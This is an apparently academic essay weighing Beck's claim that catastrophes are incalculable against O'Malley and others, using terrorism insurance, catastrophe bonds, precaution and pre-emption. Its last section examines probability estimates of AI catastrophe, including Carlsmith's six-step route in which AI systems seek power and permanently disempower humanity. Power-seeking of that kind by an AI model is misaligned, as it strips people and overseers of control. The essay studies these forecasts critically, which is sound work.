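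The Treasury came to share that suspicion. In its 2005 report it opposed renewal, arguing that free federal cover was crowding out private innovation. The actuary from the Consumer Federation, who had once run a federal programme that reinsured property against riots in American cities, had made the same point to the Senate. He said that private reinsurers came back into that market because the government charged a proper price, and that a government which gives its cover away should expect little competition from private companies.

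The long life of the terrorism programme is a weak test of Beck's claim because the programme's cover was free. The programme would have lasted whether private reinsurers were unable to carry the risk or were able to but saw no way to compete with a free product. Congress could have learned which was true by charging for the cover, as it had done with riots.

Bougen goes a little too far, however, when he describes terrorism as insurable with or without the government. The New Orleans airport could buy half its former cover for several times the price, and O'Hare could buy only a fifth of what it had before. The chairman of the Senate committee said in 2002 that terrorism insurance, where available, was often expensive and limited in amount and scope. Builders and property companies complained that lenders would not finance projects without it. A private market existed, but it was far too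 small to replace the cover that insurers had provided free before the attacks.

Ericson and Doyle are better on this point because they found both success and failure. Insurers and the government "imaginatively reconfigured markets" to keep terrorism cover going in many places, with the government as the ultimate manager of the risk. But the system was fragile. When insurers are unsure what they might lose and see a chance of both windfall profits and ruin, their decisions can cause a crisis in the availability of cover. These decisions also create new inequalities and leave some people out. Under the 2005 tariff, the owner of a building in New York paid 167 times as much as the owner of an identical one in a small town.

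Beck treated an insurer's refusal as evidence of a danger that industry or science had produced. Ericson and Doyle's finding suggests that the refusal can itself add to the harm. A developer who cannot build a tower because no bank will lend without terrorism insurance has suffered a real loss, even if no terrorist ever attacks the site.

### Catastrophe bonds

Since 1996, insurers have been able to use catastrophe bonds to pass some of their largest risks to investors in the world's bond and share markets, who have far more money than insurers do. Buyers put up their money at the start and earn more interest than they would on an ordinary bond. They get the money back at the end unless a catastrophe of the kind described in the contract occurs, in which case they lose some or all of it and the insurer can use what they lose to pay claims.

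Suppose investors put up 200 million, and there is a 2% chance each year of a hurricane severe enough to cost them the whole sum. Their expected loss is 0.02 × 200 million = 4 million a year. They might ask for 10 million a year on top of ordinary interest, which leaves 6 million to compensate them for the risk of losing everything and for the possibility that the 2% estimate is wrong. If the true chance is 4%, the expected loss doubles to 8 million, and they still come out 2 million a year ahead on average. However wrong the estimate is, the most they can lose is the 200 million they put up.

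Beck's argument about annihilation relied on multiplying a small probability by an unlimited loss. The bond caps that loss at 200 million, so its expected cost is 4 million whether the hurricane does 1 billion or 100 billion in damage. But the bond would pay for a fifth of the damage in the first case and only 0.2% in the second. If a disaster cost 10 trillion, it would pay for 0.002%. Investors have therefore priced only 200 million of the possible loss.

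Even this limited approach does not suit every hazard. By 2005 insurers had issued only two bonds that covered terrorism, and both also covered natural disasters or pandemics. Investors can consult a century of hurricane records, and hurricanes do not respond to the terms of a bond, as attackers might. A bond that paid out after an attack on a particular city would need a figure to replace the 2%, and no one had a good way to estimate it.

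Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, was one of the first sociologists to examine these arrangements. Starting from Beck's view that catastrophes were becoming less and less insurable, he asked whether the networks of reinsurers and investors behind the new products were coherent and could last. He also considered the inventiveness of liberal government and finance, which kept finding new ways to manage such losses. He placed the bonds where worries about the uninsurable meet "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity", and thought that both perspectives could help explain where the risk society was heading.

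Others used this more directly against Beck. Aradau and van Munster cite Bougen as having shown that private companies do insure against terrorism and other catastrophes. They also quote "Governable catastrophes", O'Malley's comment on Bougen's article, published the same year. O'Malley wanted researchers to look at "the variety of ways in which catastrophe risks are already being governed". He later recalled that he had also warned that Beck's argument can lead people to overrate statistical risk. They do so if they think society falls into chaos once statistical risk fails, because governments and businesses managed the future before they had it.

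The worked example does not fully support the optimistic title of O'Malley's comment. Investors, insurers and officials were doing something about catastrophes, and Beck had paid too little attention to it. But an arrangement that deals with only the first 200 million of a disaster's losses does not govern the whole disaster. Whether O'Malley's point counts against Beck depends on how much of the loss such arrangements cover, and his comment, as later writers quote it, is about their variety, not their coverage.

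### Beck's replies

Beck changed his insurance argument but never gave it up. His first answer came in 2002, before most of the criticism, in an article on terrorism that Bougen quotes. Beck conceded that private insurers would not disappear altogether, and wrote that the new question was "how to negotiate and distribute the costs of terrorist threats" among businesses, insurance companies and states. He accurately forecast what Congress would spend the following years doing. Bougen agrees that the distribution of costs was central to the debates, and objects only that legislators worked it out through particular calculations and bargains, which they could not have derived from any theory of the risk society.

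Beck also conceded more in that sentence than he seems to have realised. If the question is how to share out the costs, then somebody can bear them, and Beck can no longer claim that no institution will. He can claim only that private companies will not bear them alone. Aradau and van Munster report that in 2002 he still maintained that no private company would be willing to carry the cost of future catastrophes such as terrorist attacks. The offers to New Orleans airport contradict that claim for attacks of moderate size.

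Another reply is that terrorism is a different kind of hazard. Beck argued in his 2006 lecture that it replaces chance and accident with intention. Insurance pools work for hazards such as accidental fires because no one chooses where they strike. Terrorists choose their targets, so an owner who fits better locks and alarms may only divert the attack to another building. One policyholder's losses therefore depend on the precautions of others. Firms in the World Trade Center, for example, could do nothing about the security failures at Boston's airport that let hijackers board. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, who have no stake in Beck's theory, give much the same reason for thinking that terrorism is unusually hard to insure.

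Intention cannot be the whole explanation, though, because burglary is also deliberate and insurers cover it without difficulty. Burglaries are so numerous that they occur at a steady rate. Terrorist attacks on the scale of September 11 are both deliberate and rare, so insurers have no usable probability for them. Beck's reply therefore supports the claim that terrorism is incalculable in that first sense, but it gives no reason to think that the loss is unlimited or that nobody will bear it.

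By 2007, when Beck was answering objections to what he called the insurance principle, he wrote that the conditions for calculating risks and dealing with them through institutions break down "in part". In 1986 he had said that calculation collapses. The later wording is much easier to defend, and few of his critics would dispute it. But it also removes the sharp distinction that had made private insurance attractive as a test, since almost any type of insurance with an exclusion shows a partial breakdown.

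### What the state's promise proves

The federal backstop neither refutes nor confirms Beck's claim for terrorism as a whole. It kept terrorism insurance on sale, but private insurers needed the state's support to keep selling it. That support is not in itself evidence that the market had failed, since some legislators backed it for other reasons. One of them said in 2005 that whether the market could do the job was "not to me the primary issue". He thought the whole country should share the cost because terrorists attack a country, not the owner of the building they hit. A state may pay pensions or flood relief on the same grounds, and doing so does not show that the risks are incalculable.

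But the hearings of 2006 produced better evidence for Beck. Congress had asked the Government Accountability Office about attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and the office reported that "any purely market-driven expansion of coverage is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future". Most policies already excluded such damage before the Act, and the Act covered it only where the original policy did. A presidential working group thought the programme was otherwise holding back private reinsurance, but it agreed with the office about these weapons. It attributed the difficulty more to the nature, scale and uncertainty of the damage, "however caused", than to terrorism.

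That is close to what Beck had said about reactors twenty years earlier, and it came from officials who wanted the market to do more. Insurers had kept the same exclusions when they included ordinary terrorism cover for free, so the officials were not describing a fearful reaction to a shock. A better estimate of the probability would not have helped much either, because even a well-established chance of 1 in 1,000 a year would not persuade a company to promise money it does not have.

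The state has more money than any insurer and can tax people after the event instead of holding reserves beforehand. It can therefore bear losses that a private pool cannot, so Beck's criterion of private insurability puts the limit too low. But Congress also capped its own losses, just as a catastrophe bond caps what its buyers can lose. The Act covered losses only up to $100 billion, while at the 2006 hearing someone raised the possibility of a hydrogen bomb in New York, with losses in the trillions of dollars.

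The terms of the federal guarantee can matter as much as its size. The Treasury must certify an event as terrorism before the government pays anything, and the programme's designers had physical attacks in mind. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, an opinion piece on the 2026 bills, the actuary Hermann asks whether the programme could realistically work for a catastrophic cyberattack. A business hit by such an attack might have a policy from a federally backed insurer and still have to wait for the Treasury to decide whether the attack was terrorism.

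## 2002 to 2013: O'Malley on governing without statistics

American insurers and legislators dealt with terrorism for years with very little idea of how often attacks would happen, and O'Malley sees nothing odd in that. In his essay on uncertain governance, he accuses Beck of a "crude binary" in which people either calculate the future statistically or have "virtually no useful capacity at all to calculate". Dean had objected to the phrase "incalculable risk", but O'Malley accepts that many hazards have no reliable frequencies. He denies that this leaves anyone helpless, because courts, businesses and governments made decisions by estimate long before they had statistics, and still do.

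Beck came close to saying that people are helpless, but he allowed that they can fall back on imagination and suspicion. He grouped these resources together, however, and added that the boundary between rationality and hysteria becomes blurred. His grouping would include both an engineer's estimate and a minister's fears. O'Malley is right that these differ, and much of his work describes how.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Government* (2004), O'Malley treats risk and uncertainty as complementary techniques of government, not natural states of things. A city can govern fires through insurance rates based on past claims, which is government by risk. It can also require builders to take reasonable care, which relies on their judgement and so is government by uncertainty. Most cities govern the same fires in both ways.

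### Reasonable foresight

O'Malley traces government by uncertainty to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called the "disposition to look forward". Nineteenth-century liberals expected everyone to have it. Labourers were supposed to save for hard times, and entrepreneurs were supposed to spot opportunities before they were obvious. Judges turned this expectation into legal rules. People who break a contract generally pay only for losses that both sides could have expected when they made it, and careless people pay for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

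A pair of cases shows how this works without statistics. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour, near a wharf where men were welding. About two days later the oil caught fire, damaging the wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owners sued, but in 1961 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal, rejected their claim because the ship's engineers could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

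The owners of the damaged ships brought their own case and won in 1966. They presented evidence that a competent engineer would have known there was a small chance of a fire. The judges decided that even a small chance was reason enough to stop the leak, because stopping it would have cost nothing. They compared a danger with the cost of avoiding it, as an actuary might, but they did not need statistics on how often oil catches fire in harbours.

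The same fire was therefore unforeseeable in one case and foreseeable in the other. One reason is that the wharf's owners could not safely argue that anyone should have foreseen it. Their own men were doing the welding, so the owners would have shared the blame, and under New South Wales law at the time that would have defeated their claim. This supports O'Malley's view of uncertainty as a technique, since the result depended on who was suing and what they could safely argue. It also shows that a technique can produce firm decisions without being especially accurate.

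In *Uncertain subjects* (2000), O'Malley traces this way of governing to contract law and gives it a history separate from that of statistical risk. He also argues that in business, uncertainty often displaces statistics. A table of past losses is useful if the future will resemble the past, but an entrepreneur is trying to create something new. Knight's manufacturer, deciding whether to enlarge a factory, was in the same position.

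All this is good evidence that people can make decisions about uncertain harms without statistical frequencies, but it is a weaker answer to Beck on the hazards he cared most about. Reasonable foresight covers what a competent person could have thought of at the time, and in 1950 no competent person was thinking that chemicals in refrigerators might damage the ozone layer. A court applying the test would have held nobody liable for the damage, which is close to what Beck meant by organised irresponsibility. Negligence law also applies mostly after the harm has happened, and it requires that someone is left to sue.

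### Imagination as an official duty

The attacks of September 2001 led officials to try to foresee events well outside ordinary experience. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination, and recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing imagination". It found that, before the attacks, the military command responsible for North American airspace had imagined aircraft being used as weapons. The national counterterrorism coordinator had also worried about this, but more because of Tom Clancy's novels than intelligence reports, by the coordinator's own account.

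O'Malley is sceptical of the commission's reasoning. Thousands of specialists had been imagining attacks for years, so some of their scenarios were almost bound to resemble the one that happened. Before the attacks, nothing made that scenario stand out, and an official would have had to pick it from an enormous number of others. O'Malley also finds it ironic to give the job of imagining attacks to bureaucracies, whose claimed advantage is that they follow rules and behave predictably.

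O'Malley groups the methods that governments adopted or revived into precaution, preparedness (which includes enactment) and speculative pre-emption. The three differ a good deal in how much evidence officials need before acting.

### Precaution

Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established its cause or probability. In his essay on Descartes's demon, Ewald wrote a line that both Beck and O'Malley quote, "I must, out of precaution, imagine the worst possible". On this reading, a suspicion is enough evidence, and even far-fetched forecasts deserve attention. The usual decision is to stop an activity or not to start it. Ewald recognised that a society that lived this way would stop valuing enterprise and innovation.

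Taken literally, the rule is self-defeating. A minister who imagines the worst that a new pesticide could do would have to ban it, but the worst that the ban could do, such as causing a crop failure and a famine, would then require banning the ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists paralysis and vagueness among the standard criticisms, and distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of the principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, a stronger version, puts more emphasis on the need to take measures.

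In *Acting in an Uncertain World*, the French social scientists Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe (2009) reject readings like Ewald's altogether. For them, precaution is "measured action", a series of small, revisable decisions taken while research continues. It applies when scientific uncertainty is real and the potential damage is serious, and it calls for effective measures at a tolerable cost. Officials need a system for receiving warnings, a programme to find out more, and temporary restrictions that they can tighten or lift. They also have to consider the most pessimistic hypothesis, but need not assume that it is true.

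Callon and colleagues use BSE to show what evidence such a decision needs. British vets noticed the new cattle disease in November 1986. The government waited for proof of the disease's origin and took its first measures in July 1988. Epidemiologists confirmed the link with animal feed only in 1992, and officials recognised in March 1996 that people could catch the disease. Callon and colleagues think a precautionary government would have controlled feed and limited the eating of beef from November 1986, based on the vets' observations. They class measures taken after March 1996 as prevention rather than precaution, because the danger was known by then.

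Governments moved sooner on AIDS. France began selecting blood donors in June 1983 and Britain in September. They acted on clinical cases and a hypothesis that something in blood transmitted the disease. Researchers identified the virus in April 1984, and a test for donated blood became available early in 1985. According to Callon and colleagues, the selection of donors was incomplete but had some effect.

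Others have defended this milder reading. Stirling (2016) describes precaution as "steering innovation, not blocking it", mainly by gathering better information and considering more options. The European Environment Agency (2013) holds, in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, that different purposes call for different strengths of evidence. This is sensible, since withdrawing a food colouring should require less evidence than withdrawing a vaccine.

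O'Malley knows this literature and doubts that precaution has stifled innovation as much as Ewald feared. But he sums up precaution as requiring officials only to imagine a correlation, not to find one. That summary fits Ewald's demon better than it fits the vets, who had sick cows in front of them. The difference matters to the dispute with Beck, who is right that precaution shades into hysteria if officials act on imagination alone. But if they act on weak evidence and keep trying to improve it, precaution is an ordinary form of inquiry that also involves making a decision.

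### Enactment and expert estimates

Precaution assumes that people can still prevent the harm. Planners who doubt this prepare for the harm instead, so they need to know what the disaster would be like. In *Enacting catastrophe*, Collier (2008) uses "enactment" to mean simulating a rare disaster instead of counting past ones. He traces the practice from American planning for nuclear attack in the late 1940s, through the modelling of natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, to assessments of terrorism. In its simplest form, planners laid transparent sheets over a map, one showing the area a disaster would affect and others showing what stood there.

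An enactment needs a model of the event, an inventory of the people and things exposed to it, and an estimate of how vulnerable they are. Suppose a city wants to prepare for a bomb at a chlorine store. A model shows that, in a typical wind, the gas cloud would cover a district where 12,000 people live. Experience of industrial leaks suggests that 5% of people exposed to such a cloud need a hospital bed, which gives 12,000 × 0.05 = 600 patients. If the local hospitals can take 150, the city has to find 450 beds elsewhere. The planners have reached a useful decision without estimating how likely the bomb is.

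They cannot avoid that question for long, because other cities want money too. One use of enactment that Collier examines is a proposal to divide federal funds according to terrorism risk. This requires an estimate of how likely an attack is, which modellers usually get by asking specialists, a method they call elicitation. If two experts' estimates differ a hundredfold, so does the expected number of patients a year, and the higher figure might justify a new hospital wing that the lower one would not.

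O'Malley calls elicitation "no more than expert-informed guesswork". He is more positive about the rest, and agrees with Collier that models built on natural disasters, military damage and reactor failures probably give reasonable approximations of what terrorists could do. That seems right. Enactment can put limits on the size of a loss that has never occurred, because gas and concrete behave the same way whoever sets off the bomb. But like the insurers' terrorism models, it does almost nothing to help estimate how probable that loss is.

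Collier insists that such methods are "not merely idiosyncratic or subjective" but coherent forms of knowledge with a history. This is easier to accept for the inventory and the gas cloud than for the experts. A method can be coherent, in that everyone follows the same procedure and can explain it, even if the numbers people put into it are little better than hunches.

O'Malley adds that planners have to choose which scenarios to enact, because no city can prepare for everything its planners can imagine. Better modelling does not remove this difficulty. If planners leave out the unlikely scenarios, they risk leaving out the next September 11, which is the mistake the commission told them to avoid.

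### Pre-emption

A government that strikes first does not need to choose among so many futures, because it sets out to create one. States have long claimed a right to pre-empt an attack, but they generally needed clear evidence that the attack was imminent. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 loosened this condition, arguing that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". O'Malley, following the social theorist Melinda Cooper, calls the result speculative pre-emption, because uncertainty has become a reason to attack rather than wait.

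The reasoning resembles Beck's argument that no probability of annihilation is small enough to accept. If an attack could do boundless harm, any chance of it seems to justify war. The reasoning also has the same weakness as Ewald's version of precaution. War can also have terrible consequences of small or unknown probability, so an official who counts only the dangers of waiting has decided in advance to go to war.

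The main case was the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Beck's example of acting without knowledge. O'Malley notes that the invading governments acted as if the weapons of mass destruction existed, and would have invaded in much the same way whether or not the weapons existed. Pre-emption therefore needs very little evidence for such a large decision. The vets had better grounds for restricting cattle feed in November 1986 than these governments had for invading.

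### The appetite for knowledge

Aradau and van Munster argue that governments kept trying to find things out during the war on terror, although calling the Iraq war action without knowledge can make it sound as if they had given up. They agree that nobody could calculate the risk of terrorism in the old way, but they see in the war on terror an "insatiable quest for knowledge". Their examples are surveillance, intelligence gathering, biometric identifiers and the profiling of whole populations. An official British report found that nothing had marked out the four men who bombed London in July 2005. Aradau and van Munster reason that the authorities will want to watch everybody if terrorists look like other people.

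O'Malley takes an example from the geographer Louise Amoore. Border officials use rules that combine scraps of data, so that a ticket paid for in cash, a certain meal and a certain route together prompt a closer look. Such a rule gives officials a reason to ask another question without giving them a probability. Nobody claims that the meal causes terrorism, and the officials may drop the rule after a few weeks.

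If 50 of 50 million air passengers are planning an attack, a screening rule that picks out 90% of them and wrongly picks out 1% of everyone else will flag 45 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people. Only about 1 in 11,000 of those flagged is an attacker, so officials then need more information about half a million people. This helps to explain why the demand for information never ends. Aradau and van Munster are right that governments did not abandon calculation, but more data does not necessarily mean more knowledge, and they themselves mention research on the over-prediction of threats.

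The "precautionary risk" that Aradau and van Munster add to the Foucauldian list combines four ideas: that no level of risk is acceptable, that officials should plan for the worst case, that suspects must prove themselves harmless, and that the damage would be serious and irreversible. Older methods continue alongside it, but someone still has to decide when intelligence runs out. Aradau and van Munster quote Tony Blair asking in 2004 whether people would prefer the government to act on intelligence that might be wrong, or to do nothing and hope. They also mention suspects whom Britain held in Belmarsh prison on evidence that could be as slight as a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels.

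### Whether something changed

With this addition, Aradau and van Munster concede a good deal to Beck. They say the precautionary element is new, and they agree with him that scientific uncertainty has strained insurance. They trace precaution to a principle of foresight that emerged in German environmental law in the early 1970s, and Beck saw the risk society beginning in the same country at almost exactly that time. They had objected that his theory came out of German environmental politics and did not apply well to the war on terror, yet they derive their own central concept from the same place and apply it to the same war.

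They still disagree with Beck about the cause. They argue that the idea of terrorism as both unknowable and boundless "has emerged out of a contest over the representation of terrorism", not out of terrorism itself. This is plausible, since terrorism killed people for decades before governments spoke of it in this way. The same argument is less plausible for BSE, because scientists really did not know what was making the cows ill.

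Others in or near the tradition locate the change differently. Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, says that preparedness becomes especially prominent when threats reach the limits of insurance and nobody can calculate their probability. This is nearly Beck's threshold, except that Lakoff describes governments preparing where Beck describes society losing control. The geographer Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, describes a third way of relating to the future, working through a range of surprising possibilities, which now supplements good judgement and statistical prediction. O'Malley, by contrast, considers most of the recent techniques "only slightly more sophisticated versions" of what Bentham understood in the eighteenth century.

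O'Malley is persuasive about how planners think, since a planner imagining a chlorine cloud does roughly what a prudent merchant did when imagining a shipwreck. But eighteenth-century governments did not use that kind of reasoning as a basis for scanning every traveller's details or invading a country to forestall a danger they could not confirm. Governments now respond on a larger scale, so their mistakes harm more people. The Foucauldians therefore concede that the way governments act has changed, but not that the old methods stopped or that a new class of hazard explains the change.

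Both sides quote Ewald. Dean took from him the statement that nothing is a risk in itself, and Beck took the claim that the logic of compensation breaks down and precaution replaces it. These claims are compatible, because the first is about what a risk is and the second is about which methods people have used at different times. People can invent a way of treating dangers and later find that it no longer suits some of those dangers.

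Beck borrowed selectively, though. Ewald described three successive paradigms, responsibility, solidarity and precaution, the kind of grand sequence that Dean's allies dislike. But Ewald also predicted that the precautionary paradigm "will undoubtedly remain a paradigm of insurance, but in a new shape", whereas Beck expected society to go uninsured. Ewald was not responding to September 11, since an English version of his essay had appeared two years earlier in *The Return of the Crafty Genius* (Ewald, 1999).

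### Techniques and rituals

O'Malley has shown that people govern catastrophes without statistics, but he mostly leaves aside whether they govern them well. In *Security after Risk* (2011), an earlier version of the argument, he says of precaution that his interest is "not in evaluation so much as a mapping out" of strategies. Aradau and van Munster are blunter, saying that what matters is which arrangements make it possible to think about terrorism and act on it, not whether anyone can control it.

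In a hypothetical town, a priest blesses the river wall every spring and an engineer inspects it every autumn. The town has not flooded for fifty years. A student of government can describe both practices in the same terms, by asking what each man knows, what equipment he uses and how the townspeople behave as a result. Even excellent descriptions of this kind may not show that only the engineer's visits prevent floods. To learn that, someone has to find out whether the inspections lead to repairs and whether unrepaired walls elsewhere give way.

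One can reasonably defend the approach as a division of labour in which sociologists describe the practices and engineers or epidemiologists test them, but this weakens O'Malley's case against Beck. The "crude binary" was supposed to leave people with no *useful* capacity to calculate, so to refute it O'Malley has to evaluate the alternatives and show that they are useful. His fire insurers meet that standard because they made money for decades. Listing what governments did after 2001 does not show that their techniques were useful, and Beck would hardly dispute the list. He had written in 2002 that the central issue was "how to feign control over the uncontrollable", so he could read each new technique as another way of feigning it.

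Beck needs evidence too, because he cannot say that officials are feigning control unless he knows that they lack it. Some of the techniques can be at least partly tested. Planners can compare a model of a gas cloud with a real leak, and they can hold a rehearsal to see whether the ambulances arrive. The discovery of HIV showed that governments had been right to select blood donors a year earlier. Occupying troops could establish that Iraq had no stockpiles of the weapons it was supposed to have, although nobody can establish what Iraq would have done if left alone. O'Malley reports similar evidence for resilience training, which the American army made compulsory for 1.1 million soldiers. One part of the training drew on research that found fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress among Gulf War veterans with certain coping skills. That research is evidence about how soldiers recover, but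 it does not help anyone judge whether a catastrophe will happen.

Aradau and van Munster make the general claim that technologies for intervening in the future are "always failing", and that each failure creates a demand for more of them. The selection of blood donors shows that this is not universally true, but the claim is a very good explanation of why a useless measure might survive. After an attack, officials can say that they need more surveillance, and after a quiet year they can say that surveillance is working. But one can use this explanation only after establishing by other means that the measure is useless.

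In practice these writers often do use other means. Aradau and van Munster object that American authorities treated Latin American immigrants with more suspicion although no evidence linked them to terrorist attacks. That criticism depends on a fact about the immigrants, not on how anyone represented them. The philosopher Dupuy (2013), in *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying*, goes further and judges precaution itself. He accepts that it addresses a real problem, since some threats could endanger humanity's survival. He also accepts that neither ancient prudence nor the modern calculation of chances is adequate. But he concludes that the precautionary principle appears incapable of solving the problem. O'Malley's map of strategies gives no way to decide whether he is right.

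## 2022 to 2026: putting numbers on AI catastrophe

There have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, if the term means mass death, loss of human control or comparable large-scale harm caused by AI systems. People who discuss the subject still often estimate the probability, which they call p(doom). If these estimates are sound calculations, Beck was wrong to think that the worst hazards can't be calculated, but if they are guesses, he could count them as another way of feigning control. O'Malley would add that a guess can still be good enough to govern by, so it also matters how people use the numbers.

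### An estimate in six steps

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, described one route to catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, split the route into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research and strategy: 65%.
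2. People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future: 95%.

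Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. An engineer who multiplies failure rates for a reactor's power supplies can get those rates by counting failed generators, but nobody has a count for any of Carlsmith's steps. Carlsmith chose 40% for the third step after weighing the difficulty of controlling what a trained system aims at against the hope that testing would expose most problems before release. Knight would have classed this estimate with the manufacturer's opinion about enlarging a factory.

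The result is very sensitive to such opinions. The total falls to 1.3% if one reader puts the third and fifth steps at 20% each, and rises to 20.6% if another puts both at 80%, although neither has learned a new fact. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood", among other things. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the central estimate to more than 10%.

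Carlsmith offered the numbers mainly as a clearer way to disagree than phrases like "significant risk", and they are useful for this. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate the same steps. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that their 2023 median estimates for the first three steps were 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's own. For the last three they gave 25%, 5% and 40%. They thought dangerous systems more likely than Carlsmith did, but expected people to contain them. They put the probability of the whole route at 1%, although multiplying their medians for the steps gives only 0.2%.

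Part of this disagreement is about values rather than the future. Carlsmith regards the sixth step, whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, as largely a matter of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that step with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5% without changing any forecast of what AI systems will do. This is good evidence for the constructionist claim that a risk includes a judgement about how much the outcome matters.

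Other critics object to the reasoning or to the arithmetic. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough to support the fear of human disempowerment. If that is right, lowering Carlsmith's estimate for the fourth step by a few percentage points would not be enough, because the main reason for expecting power-seeking would be gone.

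Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty about a probability spans several orders of magnitude, and estimates the risk of AI catastrophe at about 1.6%. Suppose that two steps each have an even chance of being 2% likely or 80% likely. The average for each is 41%, which gives about 17% for both. But in three of the four combinations, the joint probability is 1.6% or less. In this example, 17% is the right figure for placing a bet, even though the risk is most likely below 2%.

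### Asking more people

Expert estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe vary widely, even in a large survey. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given much higher figures. When the question set a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that individual estimates run from practically zero to near certainty. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

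The result depends heavily on who answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard about AI and extinction asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are unlikely to be representative of others, but AI researchers who answer surveys are also self-selected.

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, described in its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It tried to get participants to debate the questions before answering them. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report the estimated probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The AI experts' median was 3%, and half of them gave figures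 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. One participant later commented under Carlsmith's post that barely any arguing had happened in their group. The Forecasting Research Institute then had 22 people who disagreed work together more closely. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many of their differences came from views of the world that go well beyond AI.

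### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now also questions a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In the ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026), panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median for 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. "Rapid" means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

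This question is better than asking only for p(doom), because by 2030 people should be able to tell roughly which of the two worlds they live in. The panel also forecast smaller, countable events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

Even careful pollsters can misdescribe an answer. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. It first reported their answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, then corrected the report after readers complained.

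In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%, and it fell to 12% if organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

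| Who answered | Event | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
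| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The Delphi figure looks far more alarming than LEAP's, especially since LEAP's experts gave only 0.08% or 1% for 2030. Much of the gap probably comes from the different definitions of catastrophe. LEAP's requires more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi definition requires more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or comparable harm to society. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so an AI accident could do less financial damage than that hurricane and still meet the Delphi definition. Newspapers could report both figures as the chance of an "AI catastrophe".

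### Whether the numbers deserve any trust

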